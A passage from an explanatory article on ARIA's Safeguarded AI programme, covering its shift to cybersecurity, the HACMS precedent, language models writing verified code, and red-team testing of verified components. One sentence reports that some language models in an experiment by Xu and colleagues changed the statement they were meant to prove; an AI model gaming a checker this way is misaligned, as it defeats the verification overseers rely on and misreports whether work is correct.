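The programme has since changed direction. ARIA stopped a competition for machine-learning research shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought they would acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the research to tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped the second round of funding for physical applications, but first-round projects continue. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

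Ammann, who has taken over as director, also gives a political reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Energy grids, medical devices and aircraft remain among its possible applications.

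The change moves the programme's main test to the domain where modelling is easiest, though none of these reasons amounts to an admission that physical systems are too hard to model. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that the ways to attack a system purely by sending it data are bounded and can in principle be fully described. It excludes deception of staff, wrongly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, and estimates that purely digital attacks cause 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks.

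The strongest precedent that ARIA offers is HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. HACMS used formal methods to harden the software of real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the software withstood determined attempts to break in. This is good evidence that proofs can help keep intruders out of a control system. It doesn't show that the helicopter would avoid a collision, which is a separate requirement that can only be proved with a model of flight.

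One of the physical applications ARIA highlights is a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes, and is working with companies to test possible uses. This is useful groundwork for a specification, but it isn't yet the working system Hatfield-Dodds asked for.

### When proofs become cheap

Proofs used to take a great deal of work. According to ARIA, verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA contrasts this with a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, in which language models were given formal specifications and had to write programs with proofs that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, and 27 per cent in Lean. These figures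 cover only the work that comes after somebody has written the specification.

Dalrymple expects AI companies to use the programme's tools for training too. He argues that a proof checker is much harder to trick than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is true as long as the AI system can't change what it has to prove. Some language models did change it in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

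Ammann argues in the thesis that as machines produce and check more of the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. The programme is therefore funding tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also funds research on how the people affected by a system should decide which risks are acceptable, since writing a specification requires that decision.

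The cybersecurity projects include a check that doesn't rely on reading formulas. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and then an independent "red team" has a week to break it. ARIA explains that the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit real attacks, and assumptions may fail in use. A successful attack on a verified component would show the team what it had left out. For a car or a power grid, the red team would also have to test for the effects of bad weather, worn parts and unexpected human behavior, which would take more than a week.
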